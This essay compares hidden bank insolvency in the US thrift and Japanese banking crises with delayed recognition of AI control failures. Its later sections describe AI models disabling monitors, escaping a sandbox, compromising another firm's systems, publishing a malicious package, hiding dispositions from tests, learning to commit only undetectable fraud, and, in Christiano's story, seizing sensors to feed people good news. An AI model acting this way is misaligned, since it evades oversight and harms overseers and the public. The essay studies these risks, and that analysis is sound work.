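# Concealed bank insolvency as a model for delayed recognition of AI control failures, and its limits

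## What concealed bank insolvency and an unrecognised AI control failure are

A bank is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. In the United States in the 1980s, hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stayed open for years while their managers and government supervisors avoided recording the losses, and something similar happened at Japan's banks in the 1990s. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar risk. A developer could lose control of one of its systems without anyone noticing at once, and the people who find out first may have reasons to keep quiet. Bank history is a possible guide to how long such a failure would stay hidden and what would reveal it. The comparison with AI is a reconstruction from the work of economists who were writing about banks.

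### How a bank can be insolvent and open

A bank's balance sheet lists its assets, mostly the loans it has made, and its liabilities, mostly the deposits it must pay back. The difference is its capital, or net worth, which belongs to the owners and takes the first losses. If a bank has $100 of loans and $95 of deposits, it has $5 of capital. If $3 of the loans go bad, the owners bear the whole loss. If $6 go bad instead, the capital is gone and the bank is $1 short of what it owes depositors.

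All of this depends on what the loans are worth, which can be measured in two ways. Book value is what an asset is worth in the accounts, often its original cost. Market value is what a buyer would pay today. The two stay close for a short loan but can move far apart for a long loan at a fixed interest rate. Long fixed-rate loans were the main business of American thrifts. A thrift, or savings and loan association, took insured deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and used them to make home loans that lasted decades. According to Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis*, there were almost 4,000 thrifts in 1980, and they held about half of the country's home mortgages.

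Take a thrift with $100 of new 30-year loans at 6% and $95 of deposits. Its borrowers will pay it about $7.26 a year for thirty years, interest and principal together. Now market interest rates rise to 12%. No borrower defaults and the payments arrive on time. But an investor can now earn 12% elsewhere, and so will pay for the thrift's loans only the sum that would produce $7.26 a year for thirty years at 12%:

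$7.26 × (1 − 1.12⁻³⁰) / 0.12 ≈ $58.50

The deposits are still $95, because savers can ask for the whole amount.

| | Book value | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | $100 | $58.50 |
| Deposits | $95 | $95 |
| Capital | $5 | −$36.50 |

A thrift is market-value insolvent when its assets are worth less at current prices than it owes, whatever its accounts show. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) defines insolvency this way.

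The missing $36.50 is a real loss, though many officials at the time thought otherwise. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the agency that insures ordinary American banks, they held that the insolvencies were only "on paper", the product of freak interest rates that would soon pass. They were partly right, because anyone who waits thirty years will collect every dollar on those loans. But the thrift must also keep its depositors for thirty years, at whatever rate they demand. If that rate is 9%, the thrift owes $8.55 in interest in the first year and earns $6, so it loses $2.55 before counting staff and buildings. It loses a little more in the second year, and by the end of that year the $5 of book capital has gone. The accounts record the loss a year at a time, while the market value reflects all of it on the day rates move.

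Waiting for rates to fall was also a worse bet than it looked because, as Thomson explains, home buyers can repay early. The thrift therefore bears the full loss when rates rise but keeps only part of the gain when they fall. If rates dropped to 4%, its 6% loans would in theory be worth about $126, but many borrowers would refinance elsewhere at the lower rate and repay only the remaining principal.

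Insolvency differs from being unable to pay. A solvent bank can run out of cash because its money is tied up in loans, while an insolvent one can keep paying its depositors for years. According to the FDIC, Roger Mehle, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because their income arrived as cash, while most of their expenses were interest that they credited to savings accounts and that savers left there. In the example, the thrift takes in $7.26 during the first year and owes savers $8.55 in interest. If the savers leave that interest in their accounts, the thrift's cash grows even though it is losing money.

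Savers left their money in thrifts because the government insured it. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a US government fund, covered thrift deposits until 1989, and in 1980 Congress raised the limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. A saver below the limit had no reason to check the thrift's finances. Robinson notes that the higher limit made it easier for insolvent thrifts to attract deposits, and that they bid for them with ever higher interest rates. The economist Edward Kane called these insolvent thrifts zombies. Thrift assets grew 56% between 1982 and 1985, while bank assets grew 24%.

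Because depositors were content, only a supervisor could close a zombie, and supervisors mostly chose not to. Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to enforce its capital rules, or not to close an institution that breaks them. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) describes the alternative, in which the supervisor requires the owners to put in new capital quickly and, if they don't, takes over or liquidates the institution. Kane's explanation for forbearance is that officials gain from delay while taxpayers pay for it.

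Very little of this concealment required anyone to lie, because the supervisors changed the accounting rules and the thrifts followed them. The FDIC gives a typical case, in which a healthy thrift takes over an insolvent one that has $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 loan worth $80,000 at market rates. The buyer entered the $20,000 shortfall in its accounts as an asset, "goodwill", which from July 1982 it could write off over as much as forty years. Thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the capital they reported under the supervisors' rules. A thrift's capital could then be measured in three ways, under the supervisors' rules, under ordinary accounting or at market value. Kane and Yu argue that the gaps between these figures spared FSLIC from entering the industry's losses in its own accounts and protected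 the careers of its top officials.

### The American and Japanese crises

In the United States, the failure dates from the surge in interest rates of 1979–81, which wiped out the thrift industry's net worth at market value, according to Romer and Weingast's *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (1991). Kane, cited by Thomson, estimated that by 1982 it would have taken $100 billion to cover FSLIC's shortfall. Official recognition began only in 1987, when Congress approved $10.8 billion for the fund, and was not complete until August 1989, when Congress abolished FSLIC and committed taxpayer money. The delay was therefore five to eight years, depending on the start and end dates chosen. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the final cost of the failures of 1986–95 at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

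Japan's banking trouble began when share prices fell in 1990 and property prices followed about a year later, leaving banks with loans that borrowers could not repay. In October 1992 the Ministry of Finance published an estimate of ¥12 trillion of bad loans at the major banks. *Dealing with a banking crisis* (Nelson and Tanaka, 2014) reports that the central bank had privately told the ministry the total was above ¥40 trillion, and that a confidential ministry paper put it at ¥50 trillion for the whole system. The crisis became system-wide in November 1997, and in late 1998 a new supervisor found two of the largest banks insolvent. The state put ¥9.3 trillion of capital into the major banks in 1998 and 1999 in return for shares and debt, so this was an outlay rather than a final loss. Yet according to *Will the U.S. Bank Recapitalization Succeed?* (Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008), six private analysts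 each judged the banking system insolvent in August 2002, while the government still denied that the banks were short of capital.

The Japanese case is less clear than the American one. Ministry officials in 1992 knew that the bad loans were several times the published figure, but they also believed that the big banks could cover the losses from profits and gains on their shareholdings. They may have been right about some of those banks at the time. Japan concealed losses from 1992, and at some point before 1998 those losses made at least two large banks insolvent.

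### What an AI control failure is

The vocabulary is less settled for AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the writing on "loss of control" never defines control. They define it broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a society could lose control of its food supply, for example, without any machine taking charge. Most of the definitions they survey are narrower and concern people's ability to oversee or restrain the AI system itself.

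The comparison with banks needs the narrower sense of "control failure", which is an event or condition in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer's safeguards do not stop it. It need not involve a catastrophe or a superhuman machine. Chin and colleagues use a wider notion, but they likewise hold that control comes in degrees and that people can lose some of it to quite modest systems.

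The definition covers an event and a condition, which are very different to look for. As an example of an event, suppose a company has an AI agent speed up some slow software. A monitoring program is part of what makes it slow, so the agent switches the monitor off, and no one notices for three weeks. This incident has a date and probably left a trace in a log, where an engineer who reads the right log will find it.

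A control failure can be a condition. An example is a model that has acquired in training a disposition to copy itself to an outside computer if it ever has access and its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. It answers questions and writes code well, and it has never had that access, so there is no log entry to find. Calling this a control failure means reading "acts" in the definition as "would act". The broader reading is worth adopting because the safeguards have already failed at the point where they should have caught the problem.

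Bank insolvency is much more like the standing condition than the incident. Nothing happened at the example thrift on the day it became insolvent. Calling it insolvent is a claim about what would happen if it had to sell its loans or if all its savers withdrew their money, just as calling the model unsafe is a claim about what it would do with the access. The equivalent of the incident would be a run on the thrift.

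The comparison has limits. An insolvency can be measured in dollars, $36.50 in the example, but there is no agreed unit for a disposition to misbehave. Insolvent institutions also sometimes recover. Kane and Yu cite a study of 237 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting in 1982. Five years later, 68 were solvent again, some because they had raised new capital, 77 were still insolvent and open, and the rest had merged or closed. A model does not lose a disposition to misbehave over time unless it is changed, although its developer may well retire it before it has occasion to misbehave, and then nobody would learn that it had the disposition.

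According to Chin and colleagues, staying in control requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Both kinds of concealment are failures of sensing, which they say can result from distortion or lagging indicators, among other causes. The book value of a 30-year loan is an extreme example of a lagging indicator. A model's test results may suffer from a worse problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model has this ability, its good behaviour in the test can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy already names evaluation awareness among the capabilities that could help a model escape oversight. Thrift examiners did not face this problem, because a 6% mortgage pays the same rate whether or not anyone is examining it.

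### From failure to action in five stages

Recognition means open acknowledgement of a loss or failure by someone with the duty and the power to act on it. A researcher's private worry or an economist's estimate does not count. The recognition lag is the time from the start of the loss or failure to that acknowledgement. It helps to divide the process from failure to correction into five stages, all of which a hidden insolvency and a hidden control failure both have to pass through.

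| Stage | US thrifts | Japanese banks | A hidden disposition in an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | 1979–81 | From 1990 | During training |
| It becomes detectable | In outline at once; thrift by thrift from 1984 | By 1991 | When a test exists that the model cannot see through, or when the model acts |
| Insiders know | 1985 at the latest | 1992 | When the developer's staff see the evidence and believe it |
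| Officials acknowledge it | 1987 in part, 1989 in full | 1998 | When the developer or a regulator says so in public |
| Someone acts | Mostly 1989–95 | 1998–2003 | When the developer withdraws, retrains or restricts the model |

Some of these dates need defending. By 1981, anyone with a bond table could see that thrifts as a group were in trouble. But valuing a particular thrift requires knowing when its loans fall due, and Kane and Yu mention that the thrifts' standard reports first included that information in March 1984. Romer and Weingast report that the head of the thrifts' regulator told Congress in late 1985 that FSLIC needed another $14–15 billion, so insiders at the top knew by then at the latest, and may have known much earlier. The detection date for Japan comes from Nelson and Tanaka, who report the ministry's estimate that 37% of the loans of the specialised housing lenders,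 the *jusen*, were already bad in March 1991.

In the AI column, acknowledgement might come in a risk report, which is a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose and why. "Officials" here includes the company's own leadership, because they are the ones who can withdraw the model.

Splitting the lag at the third stage separates the time officials did not know about the problem from the time they knew and did not disclose it. Japan's officials took roughly two years to learn the scale of the problem and then withheld it for about six. Early in 1998 the ministry's internal figure for bad loans was ¥76 trillion, more than three times the ¥21.7 trillion it had published for the previous September. The split is harder to date for the American thrifts. Kane and Yu quote a calculation that thrifts the authorities dealt with between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent under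 ordinary accounting for about 18 months on average. That figure includes no period of ignorance, because the thrifts' own accounts already showed the insolvency and supervisors had only to read them and act. It also excludes any earlier time when a thrift was insolvent only at market value.

The stages can also happen out of order or only partly. In 1987 Congress acknowledged part of the thrift problem by providing $10.8 billion for a shortfall then estimated at $50 billion. Japan acted before it acknowledged the problem. In March 1998 the state put capital into Nippon Credit Bank, which the ministry and the central bank both vouched for as solvent, and nine months later it nationalised the bank as insolvent. An AI developer could similarly retrain a model without ever saying what was wrong with the old one, so outsiders would see a fixed product but learn nothing about the failure.

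Delay in closing insolvent thrifts was expensive, though the usual figures exaggerate the added cost. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly a sixth of the final bill. But that estimate covers only the 415 thrifts that were insolvent by book value at the end of 1982, and it assumes that each owed 10% more than its tangible assets. The losses grew far less if measured from Kane's market-value figure of $100 billion for 1982. Even $25 billion was about four times FSLIC's reserves.

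Both bank crises reached the last stage. The case for expecting worse from AI starts from three things that banks supposedly have and AI developers lack. One is a ledger, where a bank must list everything it owns and owes in a single unit. Even a falsely valued loan appears there, so an examiner who doubts its value knows which line to check. An AI developer has no complete list of what its model might do.

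An outsider could work out the drop from $100 to $58.50 in the example from the loan's interest rate, its length and the market rate, all of which could be looked up or estimated without the thrift's permission. There is no equivalent market rate from which an outsider could work out how a model will behave when its inputs suggest that no one is monitoring it.

The last is forced settlement, an event that ends concealment whether or not anyone wants it to. At a bank, this is typically a demand for cash that the bank cannot meet. Deposit insurance can delay this for years, as it did for the thrifts, but the deposits remain debts that somebody eventually has to pay. A model's hidden disposition to misbehave creates no comparable debt that would force its discovery.

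## The view that AI control failures will be papered over as thrift losses were

On the simplest reading of the bank comparison, people at AI companies will hide control failures for the same reasons that officials hid thrift losses. This view depends only on who learns of a failure first and what that person gains by keeping quiet. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, treated forbearance as a failure of agency. Taxpayers relied on Congress and FSLIC to look after their money, and both used their discretion short-sightedly, in what he called a "joint policy crime".

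### Kane's account of forbearance

*How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989) uses hearings and sworn depositions to reconstruct a small version of the thrift crisis in Ohio. Home State Savings Bank, which belonged to a state-sponsored insurance fund, lost $145 million through its dealings with one corrupt securities firm. State examiners found the problem in 1980, when the losses were still small, and recommended strong and immediate action. Instead, successive state superintendents let the bank open new branches and negotiated agreements that did not bind it, while the fund approved every dividend the bank requested. In March 1985 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Home State's losses turned out to be larger than the whole fund.

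A regulator's term is short, and his next job depends on his reputation. If he closes the bank, the public blames him for the loss he has just recorded. If he waits, the loss may come out under a successor, perhaps from the rival party. In Kane's account, such officials therefore discount the future cost twice, once because it is in the future and again because somebody else may have to answer for it.

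He models the choice as a gamble. Let p be the chance that the official leaves office before the loss comes out. G is the value to his career of that clean getaway, T the value of telling the truth now, and C the value of still being in office when the fund collapses. He covers up as long as

p × G + (1 − p) × C > T, or equivalently p > (T − C) / (G − C)

In the worked example, an official values hiding the loss successfully at 6, telling the truth at 3 and a collapse at 2. He will hide the loss if he thinks his chance of success is above (3 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 1/4. An official who thinks he has a 70% chance of being caught will therefore still hide it.

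The threshold depends on how much better it is to confess than to be caught. If confessing is nearly as bad, the official will gamble at almost any odds. Kane adds that a large hidden loss encourages "best case planning", in which officials put off action until some unrealistically convenient event refills the fund. Senior people also benefit from not knowing, since they can later blame their subordinates.

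The Ohio documents show that officials knew about Home State's problems and did little. The claim that they were protecting their careers is an inference, and officials who sincerely expected Home State to recover might have behaved in much the same way.

### What the delay cost

Kane and Yu estimated the cost of FSLIC's forbearance from 1985 to 1989. They used the thrifts' quarterly reports to rebuild each balance sheet at estimated market value, with the same kind of discounting that turned $100 of loans into $58.50 in the earlier example. The government was in effect supplying capital equal to the insolvent thrifts' combined shortfall. Kane and Yu charged 20% a year on that capital, a conservative estimate of what private investors would have demanded for backing such risky firms. They then added the cost of selling or closing the thrifts, using several rates.

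The table gives the results if disposal costs 15% of a thrift's assets. For each year, the last column adds the shortfall, the disposal costs, the accumulated 20% charges and what FSLIC paid for closures during that year.

| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Shortfall ($ billion) | Cost of settling everything ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,073 | 31.8 | 119.2 |
| 1986 | 1,194 | 45.5 | 159.7 |
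| 1987 | 868 | 45.8 | 137.5 |
| 1988 | 705 | 50.7 | 185.6 |
| 1989 | 676 | 43.1 | 162.7 |

Kane and Yu conclude that the cost of delay rose on average, though not every year, and they give no single figure for what forbearance added. The bill in the table rose by $43.5 billion between the end of 1985 and the end of 1989, but this increase does not isolate the cost of delay. It includes $40.4 billion from the 20% charge, as well as thrifts that became insolvent only after 1985, and it leaves out about $38 billion that FSLIC had already spent on closures in 1986–88.

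Other economists reached very different answers about what the delay cost. DeGennaro and Thomson, whom Kane and Yu cite, followed 952 thrifts that were short of capital at the end of 1979 and put the cost at $6–12 billion. Benston and Carhill used the same filings as Kane and Yu and concluded that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers. The claim that officials delayed is therefore much better supported than any estimate of the cost.

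### The argument applied to AI

Reconstructed for AI, Kane's argument has five premises:

1. The insider learns of the failure first.
2. Delay costs the insider little.
3. Acknowledging the failure costs the insider a lot, and at once.
4. The damage grows in the meantime.
5. Other people bear most of it.

If all five hold, insiders will keep quiet for longer than the people at risk would want.

Insiders will know first about a control failure if only the developer can read the logs and test results that show it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes OpenAI and Anthropic working through tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026, and quotes the news site Axios as reporting that the problem was far more complex than the public knew. But a developer may not have read its own logs. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminologically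 minded study of that year's incidents, cite an independent laboratory's finding that AI agents had been probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March. A developer may also prefer not to know that its model has a bad disposition, and the easiest way to avoid finding out is not to run the test that would reveal it.

A thrift supervisor who delayed recognizing losses had to find a new job before the collapse to avoid blame. Staff at an AI company may only need to retire the faulty model, which works and brings in revenue until then. The premise that delay carries little risk holds only if the failure leaves little evidence outside the company, so it fits a hidden disposition in a model better than a model's break-in at another firm's servers.

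Acknowledging a control failure can mean withdrawing a product that customers and revenue depend on. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the ways that control of an AI system could fail, a case in which the people in charge see that they should shut the system down, but too much money, too many services or their own reputations depend on it. Acknowledgement can also expose a firm to legal liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, warns that firms bury the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and notes signs of this in cyber insurance. In Kane's formula, such a liability lowers T and so makes a cover-up worthwhile even when it is less likely to succeed. Yet developers do sometimes accept the losses that come with acting on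 a problem. According to Parekh, by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

The premise that damage grows is the hardest to apply to AI. An insolvent thrift loses money every year even if nobody does anything. Kane and Yu reproduce figures that suggest how fast the losses can grow. Thrifts that the authorities dealt with in 1980 had been insolvent for about 5 months and cost 11.5 cents per dollar of assets, while those dealt with in 1988 had been insolvent for 42 months and cost 31 cents, though the authorities may also have left the worst cases until last. A flaw in a model need not compound like this. If the model keeps doing the same work for the same users, the expected harm grows roughly in line with use.

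It would grow faster if the developer gave the model more access because its record looked good, or used the model to build its successors. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes another route. An AI with ambitious long-term goals has a reason to pass them on to other AIs, and could do so through shared text and perhaps one day through memory stores or continued training. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers, but still quite unlikely, so this premise is mainly a forecast about later systems.

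There is better evidence that others bear the damage. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount how OpenAI's agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how a Claude model from Anthropic published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Some insiders think the public is exposed to much worse. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports the remark in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but disagrees with him. Coxon's resignation also poses a problem for the argument, because Kane's model has one official weighing his own career, while an AI company has many employees, any of whom may decide to talk.

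### Failures that stop looking like failures

Kane's official knows about the loss and hides it, whereas staff at an AI company might see evidence of a failure and consider it normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its title phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen that hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the erosion looked more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

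Barkett and colleagues contrast normalisation with the "amoral calculator", who breaks safety rules because he expects to gain, and who closely resembles Kane's official. The calculator delays disclosing a problem he knows about, whereas normalisation delays insiders' recognition that there is anything to disclose. Heavier penalties for concealment might deter the calculator but would do little about an honest mistake.

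Barkett and colleagues argue that when an AI model passes its tests and then causes no trouble in use, both the model and the tests seem vindicated. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that makes a similar complaint about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Rehberger argues that companies let models act on such text, see nothing happen most of the time, and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. Barrett and colleagues add the next step, in which a government or company relaxes its safeguards after a quiet period because it takes the absence of accidents as proof that it never needed them.

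A clean record is some evidence of safety, but less than it seems. A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without misbehaving. At a million runs a day, it would misbehave about 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 runs resemble later ones, which is doubtful if the model can detect when it is being tested.

By 2026 the record was no longer clean, and normalisation could take another form, in which staff expect misbehaviour and worry only about catching it. In July OpenAI reported that a model in internal use had got around its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to work in, and posted results to a public website. OpenAI suspended access, trained the model further, added monitoring and put it back into use. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught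 considerably more of the misbehaviour. This improvement is useful, but it measures the safeguards more than the model's inclination to misbehave. A company that counts every blocked attempt as a success could lose interest in why the attempts continue.

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes a worse, hypothetical case in which developers adjust a model's training until their lie detectors stop firing, but the fix is only temporary. This closely resembles the thrift accounting rules, because in both cases the people in charge improve the reading without being sure that they have improved what it measures.

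The evidence that normalisation is already under way remains circumstantial. Barkett and colleagues concede that companies revising their safety policies may simply be learning, and that AI developers are much more aware of such dangers than NASA was. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety evidence, which would point to learning, or a competitor's moves, which would point to normalisation.

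### Delay as a bet on better conditions

The main objection to this view is that waiting can be sensible. Interest rates fell after 1982, and some insolvent thrifts recovered. Even Kane and Yu find that delaying closures by a year would sometimes have saved money. Assuming disposal costs of 9% of assets, a one-year delay would have saved $15.7 billion if it began at the end of 1986 and $29 billion if it began at the end of 1988. Delays beginning at the end of 1985 and 1987 would have cost $9.8 billion and $12.1 billion. These figures leave out the shortfalls at thrifts that became insolvent during the delay, which were large enough to make Kane and Yu doubt that there was any net benefit.

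A modest improvement in conditions may also not be enough. At the thrift in the earlier example, a fall in market rates from 12% to 9% would raise the value of the loans from $58.50 to about $74.60, still $20 less than it owes depositors. Rates would have to fall to about 6.5% to make it solvent, even ignoring its losses in the meantime. Many real thrifts also had new kinds of losses. Kane and Yu note that by the time interest rates had settled after 1983, bad loans had become a growing problem, above all in commercial property.

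For AI, the counterpart of falling rates would be better methods of alignment (making a model do what its developer intends) or better ways of detecting when it doesn't. If these arrive soon enough, a developer could replace a faulty model with a sound one before the fault does any harm. This is a real possibility, and it is more plausible for a model than for a 30-year loan because developers replace models often.

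Lower interest rates raised the value of every old mortgage without anyone having to find the bad ones. A new alignment method, by contrast, does nothing for a model already in use until somebody applies it, and it may not work on a fault that nobody has described. The problem is also changing as models become more capable. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) interpret the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier" as a sign of concern that safety work is falling behind. OpenAI has said, in a statement that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Neither company sounds confident that conditions will improve in time by themselves.

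The odds of the bet also depend on whether the developer hides the failure. A thrift that hid its insolvency had no effect on interest rates, but an AI developer that hides a failure withholds evidence that other researchers could use to prevent the next one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the same complaint about suppressed investigations. Secrecy may be justified for a short time, for example while a developer closes a security hole that attackers could exploit. Otherwise, hope of a better method is a reason to postpone a drastic remedy such as permanent withdrawal, but not to postpone recognizing the failure.

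Kane and Yu describe how a prudent private insurer would handle the same choice. It might let a troubled thrift stay open if closing it at once would waste something valuable, but only in return for a share of any recovery. An AI developer betting on better methods could likewise give something up while it waits, by disclosing the fault and restricting what the model may do.

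## The view that AI would be worse because nothing forces the truth out

Kane's official hides a loss in the hope of leaving office before it comes out, but he risks being caught because a bank's debts eventually fall due. If nothing ever revealed an AI control failure, p in Kane's formula would be 1, and anyone who preferred a clean getaway to telling the truth would keep quiet. The more pessimistic view is that, even without a cover-up, people could check their AI systems honestly for years, act on everything they found, and still lose control without learning of it.

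Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the fullest account of how this might happen in a short piece of fiction in 2021. He does not compare his machines with banks, so reading the story as an argument about forced settlement is an interpretation. But at least one early reader was reminded of the run-up to the 2007–08 financial crisis, and thought the story seemed to read about the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI".

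### How the checks fail in Christiano's story

The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, design machines and manage investments. People understand what the systems are doing at first, but soon they can't follow the reasoning behind a factory design or an investment, so they judge by results. Companies pay their shareholders, account balances go up, and cities stay safe in war games.

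Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw his savings. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter although it earned no revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has corrupted the communications that would have reported the loss.

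So far this is ordinary fraud, and it is discovered in the usual way. The owners then fix it by changing what they reward, because AI training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The adviser now gets a large penalty if a client later discovers a fraud. If someone corrects an audit, the corrected figures count towards the score. Satellites check what the city's own communications report.

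These are sensible repairs, but a penalty for discovered fraud can have two effects. It can make the adviser honest, or it can make the adviser avoid only those frauds that someone would discover. Christiano gives no figures, but invented ones show the problem. Suppose an honest year scores 10, an undiscovered fraud 12 and a discovered one −100, and let d be the chance of discovery. Fraud then has the higher expected score if

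12 × (1 − d) − 100 × d > 10, or equivalently d < 2/112 ≈ 1.8%

Perfect training on these scores removes every fraud whose chance of discovery is above the limit and leaves the rest. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the limit to about 0.2%. Either way, the owner sees fewer frauds, but he cannot tell from the scores alone whether the adviser has become honest or only more careful.

In the story, people respond to each new failure by adding checks, such as auditing the auditors and putting cameras in their offices. Meanwhile, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and people are getting beautiful new homes and products they like.

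For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the explanation. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones. Some AI auditors report that all is well. Others, whose training has made them more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find robots and components whose purpose they can't work out.

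By this point in the story, any catastrophe that would show up on camera would also have shown up in the forecasts, and people would have prevented it. The remaining danger is a failure that no instrument records. At the end, machines seize the sensors and data centres, feed them good news permanently, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

### Where settlement stops working

Bank-like settlement stops exposing problems once people need other machines to read the checks. Until then, a client who can't withdraw his money knows something is wrong, whatever his AI adviser reports. Training advisers against later discovery has already weakened this test, because they now prepare for it, but a missing payment still shows that something is wrong.

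Withdrawing cash is a good test of a bank because it gives the depositor the thing he wants. If he asks for $100, he either gets it or doesn't. In the story, ordinary withdrawals could keep working almost to the end, since the machine economy is rich and an adviser threatened with a penalty will have the money ready. But people are losing their safety and their say over what the machines do, and they can't withdraw those to check on them, only receive a report that they still have them.

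An owner could order a factory to stop, which is probably the closest equivalent to withdrawing money from a bank. A refusal would be alarming, but obedience would be weaker evidence, just as a thrift that pays out $10 may still be insolvent. A system that loses points for disobeying would obey a drill, even if it would refuse when every owner tried to stop every machine at once. In the world Christiano describes, nobody makes that larger demand, because the country that went first would put itself at a disadvantage.

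### How likely the story is

This story was not Christiano's main forecast. He wrote that in it alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society more competent and the outcome worse, and he placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. This particular plot must be less likely than that. He expected better mainly because he thought people, helped by AI systems, would get much more done on the problem before it was too late.

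He also assumed that each system learns exactly what its training rewards, which is making things look good to people in hindsight. He called this one of his least realistic assumptions. If systems picked up some unrelated goal instead, he thought failure would usually come somewhat earlier. He also doubted that society would be so unified, and could easily imagine a messier future in which AI systems openly steal and defraud while people shout at one another. People in that world would easily see the failures but struggle to fix them, so it doesn't support the idea that failures stay hidden.

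Readers questioned whether the checks would really become unreadable. One argued that today's technology is enormously complex, yet someone understands each layer of it, and that even a very strange mining robot would come with a report of how well it performs for its cost. Christiano answered that such reports were exactly what worried him. He said that people learn little about a system-wide danger from good results so far, and that reducing the number of near misses may only turn them into full-blown catastrophes.

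Another reader asked why an inspector AI would not earn a huge reward by exposing the plot. The objection is serious because such an AI could force the truth out, as a frightened depositor can at a bank. Christiano agreed that if the AI could make its case understandable, people would not need to rely on conflict between AIs, since they would train some systems to explain risks to them. His story therefore requires a plan that does not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He conceded that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

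Shareholders might also notice that they were receiving nothing real. Christiano himself raised this difficulty when debating similar stories by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes ways AI technology could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In one, automated companies trade more and more with each other and maximise production until they use up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Christiano asked why the owners would fare so badly if each company's AI was really working for them, since an AI chief executive who served the board would tell its members where things were heading.

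Critch replied that boards would give up these meetings because they slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to keep them too, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that an AI that serves its owners only while they check on it every day is simply misaligned.

The same answer applies to the shareholders in his own story. The AI systems achieve what owners will approve of in hindsight, so the owners see nothing to complain about even as they lose any real say. This is consistent, but it depends entirely on alignment having failed in nearly every important system at once. If even a few capable systems were honest and people had reason to believe them, the story would probably end differently.

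### Losing influence without an event

Christiano's story ends with a seizure by machines, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any such moment. Companies, governments and culture serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people to work and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and the explicit controls weaken with it. A firm might automate its accounts department one year and its management the next, each time for a good commercial reason.

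Much of this falls outside the narrow definition of a control failure, because every AI system involved may be doing what its developer intended, but it fits the wider definition that Chin and colleagues use. This matters for the comparison with banks because it leaves the recognition lag without a clear starting date. There may also be no insider who knows the truth, since no single company can see the whole change.

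Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to mask the shift. Suppose all income goes to people today, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the whole economy, including the part that AI systems run for their own further growth, grows by 10%. After twenty years people are 81% richer and their income has risen every year, but they receive about 27% of the total. The thrift in the earlier example, by contrast, recorded a small loss every year, so its accounts would eventually have shown that it was insolvent.

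As Kulveit and colleagues point out, there is also no external benchmark for how well an economy or a state serves its people. Thrift loans could at least be compared with the market interest rate. Kulveit and colleagues propose trying to estimate how much influence people have lost, so they evidently think the problem can be measured.

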